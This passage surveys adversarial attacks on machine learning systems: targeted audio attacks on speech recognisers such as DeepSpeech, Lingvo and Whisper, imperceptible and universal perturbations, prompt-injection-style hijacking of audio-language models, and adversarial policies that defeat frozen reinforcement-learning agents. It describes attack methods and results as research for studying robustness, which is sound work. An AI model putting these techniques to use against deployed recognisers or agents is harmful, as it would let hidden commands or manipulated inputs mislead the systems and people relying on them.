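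A targeted attack, which aims for a particular output, is harder on speech than on images. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, but a recogniser can produce any sentence. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) puts the number of possible five-word English sequences at about 10²⁶. The attacker must get every letter right, and doesn't know in advance which audio frames should carry which letter. Untargeted attacks, which aim only to cause an error, are easier, but the error may only be a misspelling. Before 2018, the leading targeted method, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded like the original.

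### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction. They had white-box access to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech and looked for a quiet sound δ that, when added to a recording x, would make the transcript exactly match a target phrase t.

They measured the loudness of a sound in decibels by the peak of its wave, dB(x) = maxᵢ 20 · log₁₀(xᵢ), and the distortion as the loudness of the added sound δ minus that of the recording x, dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x). A negative value means the added sound is quieter than the recording, and every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in the height of the wave.

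Ideally, the attacker would minimise the distortion subject to the condition that the transcript is t. But a transcript either matches or it doesn't, so this condition gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore solved a softer problem:

minimise |δ|² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The first term keeps the change small, the second moves the transcript towards t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar search on pictures, with the loss for a single label instead of the CTC loss. The alignment doesn't need to be known in advance, because the CTC loss sums over all the ways of fitting the sentence to the frames. Each time Carlini and Wagner found a solution, they lowered the loudness limit τ and searched again, until they could find no quieter one.

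The test used 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of spoken sentences, with ten randomly chosen wrong transcripts as targets for each. In all 1,000 cases, the recogniser's output matched the target letter for letter. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning the added sound peaked at about 3% of the peak of the speech. Carlini and Wagner compared this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Distortion varied widely, with a 95% interval from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the added sound peaks at 18% of the peak of the speech.

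Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easier than making it produce a sentence, and took a change to the audio quieter than −45 dB. This helps explain why longer recordings were easier to attack, since the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly match the target. Starting from classical music instead of speech required a louder change, −20 dB on average.

The experiment also tested the linear explanation of adversarial inputs. The one-step fast gradient sign method could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss for the target sentence fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner concluded that linearity does not hold for audio, and attributed this to the fixed formula applied to the sound and the many recurrent steps. Goodfellow and colleagues had used their one-step method on images only to cause errors, so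 the two results are not directly comparable. Still, local linearity cannot explain how an attacker controls a whole sentence.

In the same month, *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) reported an 87% success rate for targeted attacks on a simpler system that classifies speech. The attack did not require knowing the system's design or weights, and the added noise did not change what 89% of listeners heard. The system gives each recording one label, so it is much closer to an image classifier than DeepSpeech is.

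### Hiding the change from listeners

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Wagner and other researchers had already attacked recognisers by synthesising new sounds that people took for noise and recognisers transcribed as commands. These sounds worked through a loudspeaker, but against older recognisers that were not neural networks. The 2018 attack could instead alter an existing recording, and the sound it added was quiet but often audible.

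Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, made the added sound much harder to hear by using masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each moment of a recording, they calculated how strong an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would notice it. They first found a small change that produced the target sentence, then adjusted it to keep as much of it as possible below this threshold. The added sound no longer had to be quiet overall, as long as the speech masked it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had applied the same principle to Kaldi, a recogniser that is only partly a neural network.

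Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a leading neural recogniser of the time. Their attack made Lingvo produce the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings, whereas it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. They then recruited 80 people online to listen to a sample.

| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered recording | Masked attack | 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains some noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
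| Identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But when listeners heard an original and its masked version together, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the change was easy to miss in ordinary use and sometimes audible in a direct comparison.

Neither attack worked when played aloud, because echoes and equipment distort the added sound. In simulated rooms, the success rate of both fell to zero. Qin and colleagues then optimised the change over many simulated rooms, which raised the success rate in new simulated rooms to over 60%. Adding the masking step reduced the success rate to about 50%, and listeners heard noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 6% of unaltered ones. The team did not get the attack to work in a real room.

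*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey that includes its own experiments, listed three attacks that hid commands in ordinary-sounding audio and worked through the air, at distances of up to two metres. Such attacks could take hours to prepare, and background noise could defeat them. The 100% success rates apply only to audio files fed directly into the recogniser.

### Transfer between recognisers

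Adversarial pictures often transfer between networks, but Abdullah and colleagues found that adversarial recordings did not. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data and settings but different random seeds, then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 98 recordings with eleven target sentences, such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 resulting adversarial recordings produced its target sentence on another copy, even among the ten most likely transcripts. The result was the same for copies trained with identical seeds, which the survey attributed to small random variations in graphics chips' calculations. About 240,000 recordings made with a second attack method also failed to transfer.

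The large apparent difference from images may partly reflect a stricter definition of success. Szegedy and colleagues counted any misclassification as a successful transfer, whereas Abdullah and colleagues required one exact sentence. When the target was only the second most likely transcript of the original recording, 6.5% of the quieter attacks and 40% of the louder ones did transfer.

Two years later, in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and a third researcher tested whether speech attacks transferred between networks less often than image attacks because their targets were more precise. They attacked a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories. When the attack dictated only the top category, it transferred more than 30% of the time. When it had to dictate more of the ranking, the rate fell towards 10%, which they treated as chance, although the attack still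 succeeded over 95% of the time on the network used to build it. They also gave speech attacks an easier goal, adding the word "But" to the start of a transcript, and 18% of these transferred. Much of the gap between speech and images therefore came from the attacker's goal.

The type of recogniser mattered too. Many newer models first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and only then learn to transcribe. Developers call this self-supervised pretraining. Olivier and colleagues built 85 adversarial recordings using such models and played them to twelve others:

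| Recognisers | Share of target words produced | Word error rate, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on similar data | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on different data | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100% unless it is capped. The share of target words is a more lenient measure than the exact match used in the earlier study, but the contrast between the groups is clear. Olivier and colleagues suggested that pretraining makes different models learn more of the same features, but did not test this directly.

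Abdullah and colleagues also suspected that attacks might pass from a public model to a private version that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for untargeted attacks in *TransferBreaker*. They used four public models and versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and built the attacks without querying the fine-tuned versions. The attacks raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. A new form of adversarial training reduced it to 27.8%, but the defence needed an extra component to deal with attackers who know about it and train their own imitation of the private model. Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights secret is therefore weak protection if the original model is public.

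### Whisper and two kinds of robustness

OpenAI's recogniser Whisper provides a test of whether better training removes the weakness. It learned from about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech and copes unusually well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared its performance under random noise and under noise chosen by a white-box attacker. Their table also included a model from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, trained on much less data. These are the word error rates on 75 audiobook excerpts:

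| Model | No noise | Random noise as strong as the speech | Chosen noise, 40 dB below the speech | Chosen noise, 35 dB below the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Adversarial noise 40 dB below the speech, with one ten-thousandth of its energy, did about as much damage to the largest Whisper model as random noise as strong as the speech. Whisper small and SpeechBrain's model are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small performed far better under random noise, but the two were almost equal under attack. Whisper's more varied training data had improved its average-case performance without measurably improving its worst case.

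The error rate at 40 dB fell from 96.1% in the smallest of these Whisper models to 34.1% in the largest, which gives some support to the immaturity version of the claim. But the largest model, which got over 98% of words right on clean speech, still got about a third wrong under attack.

Whisper's multilingual models also have a component that identifies the language before transcription. When Olivier and Raj attacked only this component, with noise 45 dB below the speech, the word error rate for Armenian and Lithuanian exceeded 100%. The attack had less effect on languages with more training data. A defence that adds random noise to every recording reduced one model's error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised its error rate on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

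These attacks mostly needed a new calculation for each recording. But Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, found that a single 0.64-second sound, placed before the speech, could make a Whisper model return an empty transcript for almost any recording. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces an end marker, and the sound makes it produce this marker immediately. Raina and colleagues computed a separate sound for each of eight models, and each sound suppressed the entire transcript for more than 97% of new recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

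The muting attack was easy to block in its original form. Wong and Shen (*Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, 2025) proposed a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, 2026) tested a low-pass filter and several forms of adversarial training on Whisper-small. They also introduced an attack that alters a numerical description of the speech and synthesises a new recording from it, instead of adding noise to the original. The table gives word error rates and includes one representative form of adversarial training.

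| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Strongest added-noise attack on the defended models | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% |
| Resynthesised speech | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% |

Abdullah and colleagues argued in 2020 that adversarial training would not be an effective defence for speech, partly because it would reduce ordinary accuracy. In tests by Liao and colleagues, it reduced ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point and stopped the muting sound almost completely. But they built every attack against the undefended model, so the figures do not show how well the defences would work against attacks optimised to defeat them. In the last row, as with images and text, training on one kind of attack gave little protection against another. However, resynthesised speech is hard to compare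 with added noise, because the limit on the change applies to the description of the speech and not to the loudness of the difference.

### Audio-language models and the perception version

Newer systems connect an audio encoder, which converts sound into numbers, to a large language model that can answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) steered one such system, Qwen2-Audio, towards outputs they chose. They needed access only to the encoder, and one perturbation worked across many recordings and speakers. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) manipulated several models with changes to the audio disguised as natural reverberation.

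Some attacks on these systems need no hidden signal. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) tested whether models would accept a false claim that a recording contained a particular sound, such as a car horn. When the sound was absent but plausible in context, the claim misled the model Qwen2.5-Omni 28.3% of the time if it appeared in a written question and 94.6% of the time if a voice in the recording said it. This attack is closer to the misleading sentences that Jia and Liang added to paragraphs than to Carlini and Wagner's noise.

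Attacks on speech recognisers are strong evidence against the claim that the weakness was specific to machine vision. DeepSpeech, Lingvo and Whisper do not process images, yet attackers could make all three transcribe whole sentences of the attackers' choosing, which is more control than forcing one wrong label. Early attacks failed to transfer between recognisers, unlike the usual results for images. This made the attacks less practical, but the recognisers were still vulnerable.

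These failures do not refute the perception version of the claim, which predicts them. A recogniser turns a raw signal into symbols, just as an image classifier does. The audio-language models also fit this version, since Ziv and colleagues attacked the language model through its encoder. A defender can say that the language model received a corrupted input and responded to it normally. To answer that defence, a critic would need a system that receives accurate information about its situation and still fails.

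## Reinforcement-learning policies attacked through altered observations and through opponents

A reinforcement-learning agent acts repeatedly in an environment. At each time step it receives an observation, a list of numbers that describes its situation, and its policy turns that observation into an action. The observation might be the picture on a screen, the angles of a robot's joints or the positions of objects on a map. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward the agent collects. Each action also affects what the agent observes next, so one mistake can leave it in a position it can't recover from.

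An adversary can attack a reinforcement-learning agent in two ways. It can alter the agent's observations before they reach the policy, much as an attacker alters a picture or a recording. It can also act in the same environment, so that the agent accurately observes a situation the adversary has arranged. Only the second kind of attack can test whether a system fails despite accurate information.

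### Altered frames in Atari games

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three algorithms. One, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The other two, TRPO and A3C, train a network to output a probability for each action. Each observation consisted of the last four screen images, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which gave 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

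A screen image has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy usually prefers the right action, and used the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely. In many cases, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image records brightness in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the image is stored that way. An attacker would therefore have to change the values inside the agent's software rather than tamper with the screen.

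Larger changes to a few pixels did even more damage for the same total amount of change. In Pong, the most harmful change of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and DQN agents were the easiest to disrupt. Perturbations also transferred between agents trained for the same game. Those computed on a second agent did less harm than those computed on the attacked agent itself, and even less if a different algorithm had trained the second agent, but they still significantly lowered the score in most games.

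Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared adversarial changes with random noise on a Pong agent. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected its play, while adversarial changes succeeded at about a tenth of the level that noise needed. The agent's network estimates the reward it can expect from the current position, and this estimate is high just before the agent scores. Altering frames only at those moments, about 120 per game, was very effective, while altering every tenth frame, about 125 per game, did little harm.

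Retraining the Pong agent on altered frames made it resistant to the same attack method, even when the changes were larger than those used in training. Kos and Song warned that slower attacks based on optimisation might still work.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a similar effect of timing in five Atari games. Attacking only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another did as much damage as attacking every frame, while altering a quarter as many frames. They also steered agents to chosen states, succeeding more than 70% of the time. A video model predicted what the screen would show after different sequences of actions, and a planner picked the sequence that ended closest to the target. The attack then altered each frame so that the agent would take the next planned action. Like an attack that makes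 a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence, this controls a whole series of outputs.

### Whether the pixels explain the result

These experiments are weak evidence against the claim that the weakness was specific to machine vision, because the agents processed pixels with convolutional networks and so contained image models. Lin and colleagues asked whether an agent that inherits a network's ability to recognise patterns also inherits its vulnerability. Someone who thinks the weakness is specific to image models would also answer yes.

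The Pong agent is harder to explain under the immaturity version of the claim. Kos and Song trained it until it consistently earned the best possible score, and it still failed under changes of 0.001 per pixel. A defender of that version can reply that the score measures only play against the game's built-in opponent, and that Pong is a very simple task.

To test whether a policy is vulnerable apart from its use of images, researchers have to attack an agent that doesn't use them. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) included continuous-control tasks, in which a policy outputs quantities such as the force to apply at each joint and usually reads measurements of a simulated body instead of a screen. The paper concentrated on universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that an attacker can add to many observations without recalculating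 them. The attacks behaved much as they did in the Atari games. Some, which worked by lowering the network's estimate of its expected reward, needed much larger changes, of at least 0.2. A lower estimate does not necessarily lead to a worse action.

Attacks on observations therefore do not require pixels. But as Adam Gleave pointed out in a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, an attacker with enough control to rewrite a robot's sensor readings has much easier ways to break the robot. The defence that the system responded normally to a corrupted input also applies here.

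### Opponents as attackers

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked a victim agent through another agent in the same environment. This adversary can make only the game's legal moves. It cannot alter the victim's observations directly and can influence them only by moving its own body. An agent trained in this way to make one particular opponent fail is called an adversarial policy.

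The method depends on freezing the victim, so that its policy no longer changes. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a_α and the victim's action a_ν. Let T give the probabilities of the possible next states, and let R_α be the adversary's reward. If the victim's policy π_ν is fixed, its actions become part of the environment:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν) and R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′), where a_ν is drawn from π_ν(· | s)

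The adversary now faces the single-agent problem of finding a policy that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R′_α(s⁽ᵗ⁾, a_α⁽ᵗ⁾, s⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾), where the discount γ (0.99 in these experiments) makes later rewards count slightly less. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for such a policy by playing repeatedly against the victim, so the attacker needs only black-box access.

Rock-paper-scissors has no best move against an opponent who can adapt, but it can have one against a frozen opponent. Suppose a frozen victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points per game, while rock averages −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Paper is therefore the best move against this victim, and an algorithm can find it by trial and error.

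Freezing the policy also matches ordinary practice. Developers of safety-critical systems usually stop training a policy after testing it, so that it can't develop new faults.

A team at OpenAI had trained the victim policies to play wrestling and football games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policies had learned by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each received the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Some of the networks had a memory of earlier steps, but none processed images.

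Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Gleave told Filan that he had expected this method to fail, because an untrained agent would hardly ever beat a capable victim and so would have nothing to learn from. Michael Dennis, a co-author, persisted with it.

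| Game | Victim's task | What the adversary learned to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to a finish line | Lie on the ground in a contorted position | Won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker |
| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty against a goalkeeper | Fall over and wriggle | Beat the typical victim more often than normal goalkeepers did |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the opponent falls | Kneel in the centre of the ring | One victim fell in 88% of games; win rates of 62% and 45% against two others, below normal opponents |
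| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | No effective strategy | Poor win rates |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up, and the runner often fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the normally stable kicker missed the ball or sometimes fell. A person watching would see an opponent that had collapsed and was not trying to play.

In sumo, the adversary has a harder task because it loses if it falls. It knelt without trying to push the victim over, and won about as often as a normal opponent.

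### What the controls rule out

The victim's unfamiliarity with an opponent on the ground can't alone explain the adversary's 86% win rate. Gleave and colleagues also tested one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both were unlike anything in the victims' training, and the random one looked much like the adversary, but both opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo.

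The control is less clear in Kick and Defend, where the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games. A goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker doesn't score, and these kickers often failed to score even against an opponent that did nothing.

The adversary might also have won by physically getting in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the victim by replacing its inputs for the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They left its weights unchanged. The table shows how often the opponent won in You Shall Not Pass.

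| Opponent | Against the normal victim | Against the blindfolded victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | No more than 1% |

The victim did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, as one would expect. But when it could not see the adversary, the victim won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the victim observed, since it did nothing that could physically stop a runner.

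This control also weakens the defence of the perception version. The victim lost when it received exact information about its opponent and won when blindfolded with false information, so the fault lay in the policy's response to a correct observation. Accurate information never worsens an ideal reasoner's expected result, because the reasoner can ignore it. A defender can still point out that joint positions are a continuous stream of sensor data, and that these policies react to it without planning. The result therefore narrows the perception version but does not rule out that planning would help.

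The outcomes also form a cycle: the adversary beats the normal victim, the normal blocker beats the blindfolded victim, and the blindfolded victim beats the adversary. In a game with such cycles, beating a strong opponent doesn't guarantee beating a weak one. This is unexpected in football and wrestling, where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

In a third comparison, Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be more vulnerable when the opponent controlled more of the observation, as in the linear argument about images. A humanoid opponent's joints supply 24 numbers and an ant's 15, and adversaries did much worse in the ant version of Sumo. But the ants are also much harder to topple, because they have four legs and a low centre of mass. Gleave acknowledged this confound to Filan, who suggested matching an ant adversary against a humanoid victim. The team had not tried this because it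 used only OpenAI's ready-made agents.

Finally, the researchers recorded the activations of the victim's network, the numbers its internal layers produce while it plays. They fitted a statistical model to activations from games against one normal opponent and used it to measure how probable the activations from other games were. Activations were least probable against the adversary. The paper describes those against the random opponent as only slightly more probable, although Gleave later told Filan that the gap was large. If the paper's description is right, unusual activations can't fully explain the victim's losses, because the random opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend.

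Gleave's best guess was that self-play teaches a victim to use any clue that helps against its usual opponents. A kicker might learn to step sideways depending on which way the goalkeeper faces. A goalkeeper lying in a strange position could push that clue to an extreme, and the kicker's exaggerated response would upset its balance. This resembles spam filters' reliance on a few heavily weighted words, but Gleave told Filan that nobody really understood the failure. The victims were not fragile in general, and one coped well when OpenAI's team pushed it with random forces.

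### Self-play and attempts to repair the victim

This attack works even on agents trained by self-play, which resembles adversarial training because the opponent is always trying to win. Such an agent learns to withstand only the strategies its opponent tries. When the researchers continued training a normal opponent against the frozen victim, the opponent did not improve, because the two agents had settled into a local equilibrium in which neither could gain by a small change of strategy. The adversary started from random weights instead and found a very different strategy that the normal opponent had never reached.

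The obvious defense is to keep training the victim against its adversary. In the game You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues found that a victim retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play normal opponents. One retrained against both kept most of its skill, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

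Neither repaired victim withstood a new attack. When the researchers froze each one and trained a new adversary against it, that adversary won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original victim, and it also beat the original victim. But the new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the repair had protected the victims against confusion and forced the adversaries to interfere physically. They suggested that training against many successive adversaries might work better.

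One objection is that the contest is unfair to the victim, which cannot learn while the adversary practises against it for millions of steps. Gleave had some sympathy with this, and told Filan that an opponent who could erase his memory after every game of chess would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. The victim's inability to learn explains why the adversary could find a weakness, but not why the weakness was so severe, since even then a person would be unlikely to fall over because a goalkeeper was lying on the ground.

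The results have other limits. The victims were good by the standards of simulated robots, but Gleave said they were "not about to win the World Cup". All the games came from one suite, and all the reported attacks in the penalty game targeted the kicker. A goalkeeper may be harder to exploit, because an adversarial kicker must both disable it and score.

Later work reduced the dependence on that suite. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) cites attacks by other researchers on simulated Pong robots and StarCraft II agents. It also describes a study in which adversarial cars caused driving policies trained by imitation to crash, even when the rules counted only collisions that the victim could have prevented.

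### Fewer inputs and wider experience

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the weakness depended on complicated observations. Their robot carries two boxes across a flat map to a cart. It observes about a dozen numbers: the coordinates of the objects and agents, and how many boxes each agent is holding. A simulated human walks on the other side of a road that neither can cross, so it can't obstruct the robot and its position is irrelevant to the task.

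The researchers trained five robots alongside a human that moved at random, and the robots then earned close to the maximum of 6 points. They also trained three adversarial humans for each robot. These reduced a robot's average score by up to 126%, to below zero, which is possible because every time step carries a small penalty. The adversaries typically loitered near a corner of the map. The robot delivered the first box, then froze permanently on the way to the second. Some adversaries did even more damage to robots they had not trained against.

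The network had only two layers of 64 units and no image processing, so this is further evidence against the claim that the weakness was specific to machine vision. But these victims trained under easier conditions than Gleave's. Their training partner was not trying to make them fail, and it rarely wandered far because it changed direction at every step. When Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human that walked 5 to 15 steps at a time and covered more of the map, the effect disappeared. The lowest average score against any adversary was 5.27. It is unclear from the paper whether they trained fresh adversaries against the new robots, which would have been a harder test.

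Czempin and Gleave tested the effect of the number of inputs more cleanly than the comparison of humanoids with ants does. In their game Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. The 2019 attack failed in this game. They then let each player send one of 50 meaningless signals to the other at every step. The signals affected neither the physics nor the score, so a perfect player would ignore them. The attack worked with 50 signals and with 100, but failed with very few.

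The body, rules and task were the same in each case, so the extra inputs made the difference. This fits the idea that an adversary benefits from controlling more of the victim's observation. Lim and Soh's adversaries controlled very little of it, however, so there is no fixed minimum. The two experiments are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much of the range of observations the adversary can produce was covered in the victim's training. More inputs widen that range, and a training partner that explores more widely leaves less of it unfamiliar.

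### Which training methods make agents harder to exploit

In game theory, a best response is the strongest possible reply to a fixed policy, and the policy's exploitability measures how well that reply does. Because nobody can compute a best response exactly in a complicated game, researchers instead train an exploiter against the frozen agent, as Gleave and colleagues did. The exploiter's performance gives only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, so a failed attack may only mean that the exploiter was weak.

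Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against a wider range of opponents makes a victim harder to exploit. They trained a victim against a population of separately initialised opponents, all learning at the same time. In Laser Tag, a game of hiding and shooting on a grid, adversaries overtook ordinary self-play victims after fewer than 15 million training steps on average, while the victims had trained for 25 million, though some of these victims resisted. Against victims trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as many steps.

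Training 80 opponents and a victim for this extra protection takes 81 times as many agent-steps as training the victim alone. The protection also only delayed the attack, because adversaries that kept training eventually beat these victims on average. In Simple Push, training with two opponents made the victim much more robust, and adding more helped little. Czempin and Gleave suggested that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows. They tested only the 2019 attack, so a stronger one might beat the defended victims sooner.

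Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared more elaborate methods on the video game Street Fighter II. Independent learning trains both players at once, each against the other's current version. Two-timescale learning does the same but makes one player learn more slowly. Fictitious self-play draws opponents at random from all earlier versions. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose a mixture of earlier versions by solving the game among them. League training also includes agents trained only to exploit the main ones.

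Ding froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained an exploiter against them until it stopped improving. The ratings in the table use the Elo system from chess, and each pair of figures is for agents on the left and right of the screen.

| Training method | Best rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice against the game's built-in opponent | Not rated | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
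| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the best league agent was rated 600 points above the best independent learner, which under the Elo formula means it should win about 97% of games between them. Yet the exploiter beat the league agent in 94% of games and the independent learner in 96%. The league agent was much stronger against ordinary opponents but barely more robust, even though league training had used exploiters of its own.

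Human players could exploit the agents too, beating them fairly consistently by crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moment. These agents observe the screen as pixels, so the weakness could again be specific to vision. But a well-timed low kick is an ordinary tactic and is hard to describe as a trick on an image model. The agents were also far from expert, and the game's built-in opponent could defeat most of them.

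The ranking of methods differs in other games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) measured exploitability in games where players cannot see everything their opponent has done. Generic policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely, did best. PSRO and several other algorithms with game-theoretic foundations mostly did worse, and the rest of these algorithms matched the generic methods only in some cases. PSRO had been one of the better methods in Street Fighter, though by a small margin. A theoretical guarantee that a method will approach an unexploitable policy is therefore a poor guide to how well it does with limited training.

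More training helped in one case. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training exploiters against saved versions of it. Exploiters gained about 1 point per round against a version with 10,000 steps of training, and they gained less as Solly's self-play continued. This gives some support, in a game without images, to the idea that the weakness reflects immaturity. The exploiters used small networks and a single algorithm, so they could have missed weaknesses that a stronger search would find.

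Adversarial training against too weak an adversary can make a policy look more robust than it is. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trained humanoid robots to keep moving under attack, argued that an adversary rewarded only for reducing the robot's score may stop improving, leaving the robot robust to little beyond that adversary. The paper therefore also rewarded the adversary for causing specific safety failures. Similarly, training text classifiers on a fast, weak attack left them vulnerable to a stronger one.

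Failures can also be found without a hostile opponent. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for starting positions in a football video game from which TiZero, a leading trained agent, plays badly. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells and kept the most damaging positions found for each. It found a variety of weaknesses, including offside errors.

In cooperative games, an adversary can ruin the result by refusing to help, which doesn't reveal a weakness in the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore required the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. One victim scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with the adversary. It had learned to expect both players to move around each other clockwise, and the adversary went the other way. Two people with different habits might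 also collide at first, but they would normally adjust.

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied a third kind of attack, in which the adversary removes some of the victim's legal actions. In poker games of increasing size, removals chosen by a trained adversary did up to 4.8 times as much damage as random ones. This is weaker evidence of a defect in the victim, since even a perfect player would do worse without its best moves.

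The experiments with robots and fighting games do not rule out the possibility that only immature systems have the weakness, because those victims did not outperform the best people. Gleave told Filan he suspected that an adversary could still beat even a state-of-the-art neural network if it played without looking ahead. He expected a program that also searches through future moves, as the Go program AlphaGo does, to be much harder to fool, because it could see the consequences of a bad move before making it. Nobody had tried the attack on such a program at the time, and the later contest with KataGo tested his prediction.

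## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by a player that loses to amateurs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. David Wu's KataGo, published in 2019, is stronger still, and anyone can download it. It receives the exact position of every stone instead of a picture, searches through future moves and outplays the best human players. A repeatable way to beat it would therefore count against all three narrow readings.

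### The rules, and how KataGo chooses a move

Stones never move, but players can capture them. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players often leave doomed enemy stones, known as dead stones, on the board because capturing them would waste moves.

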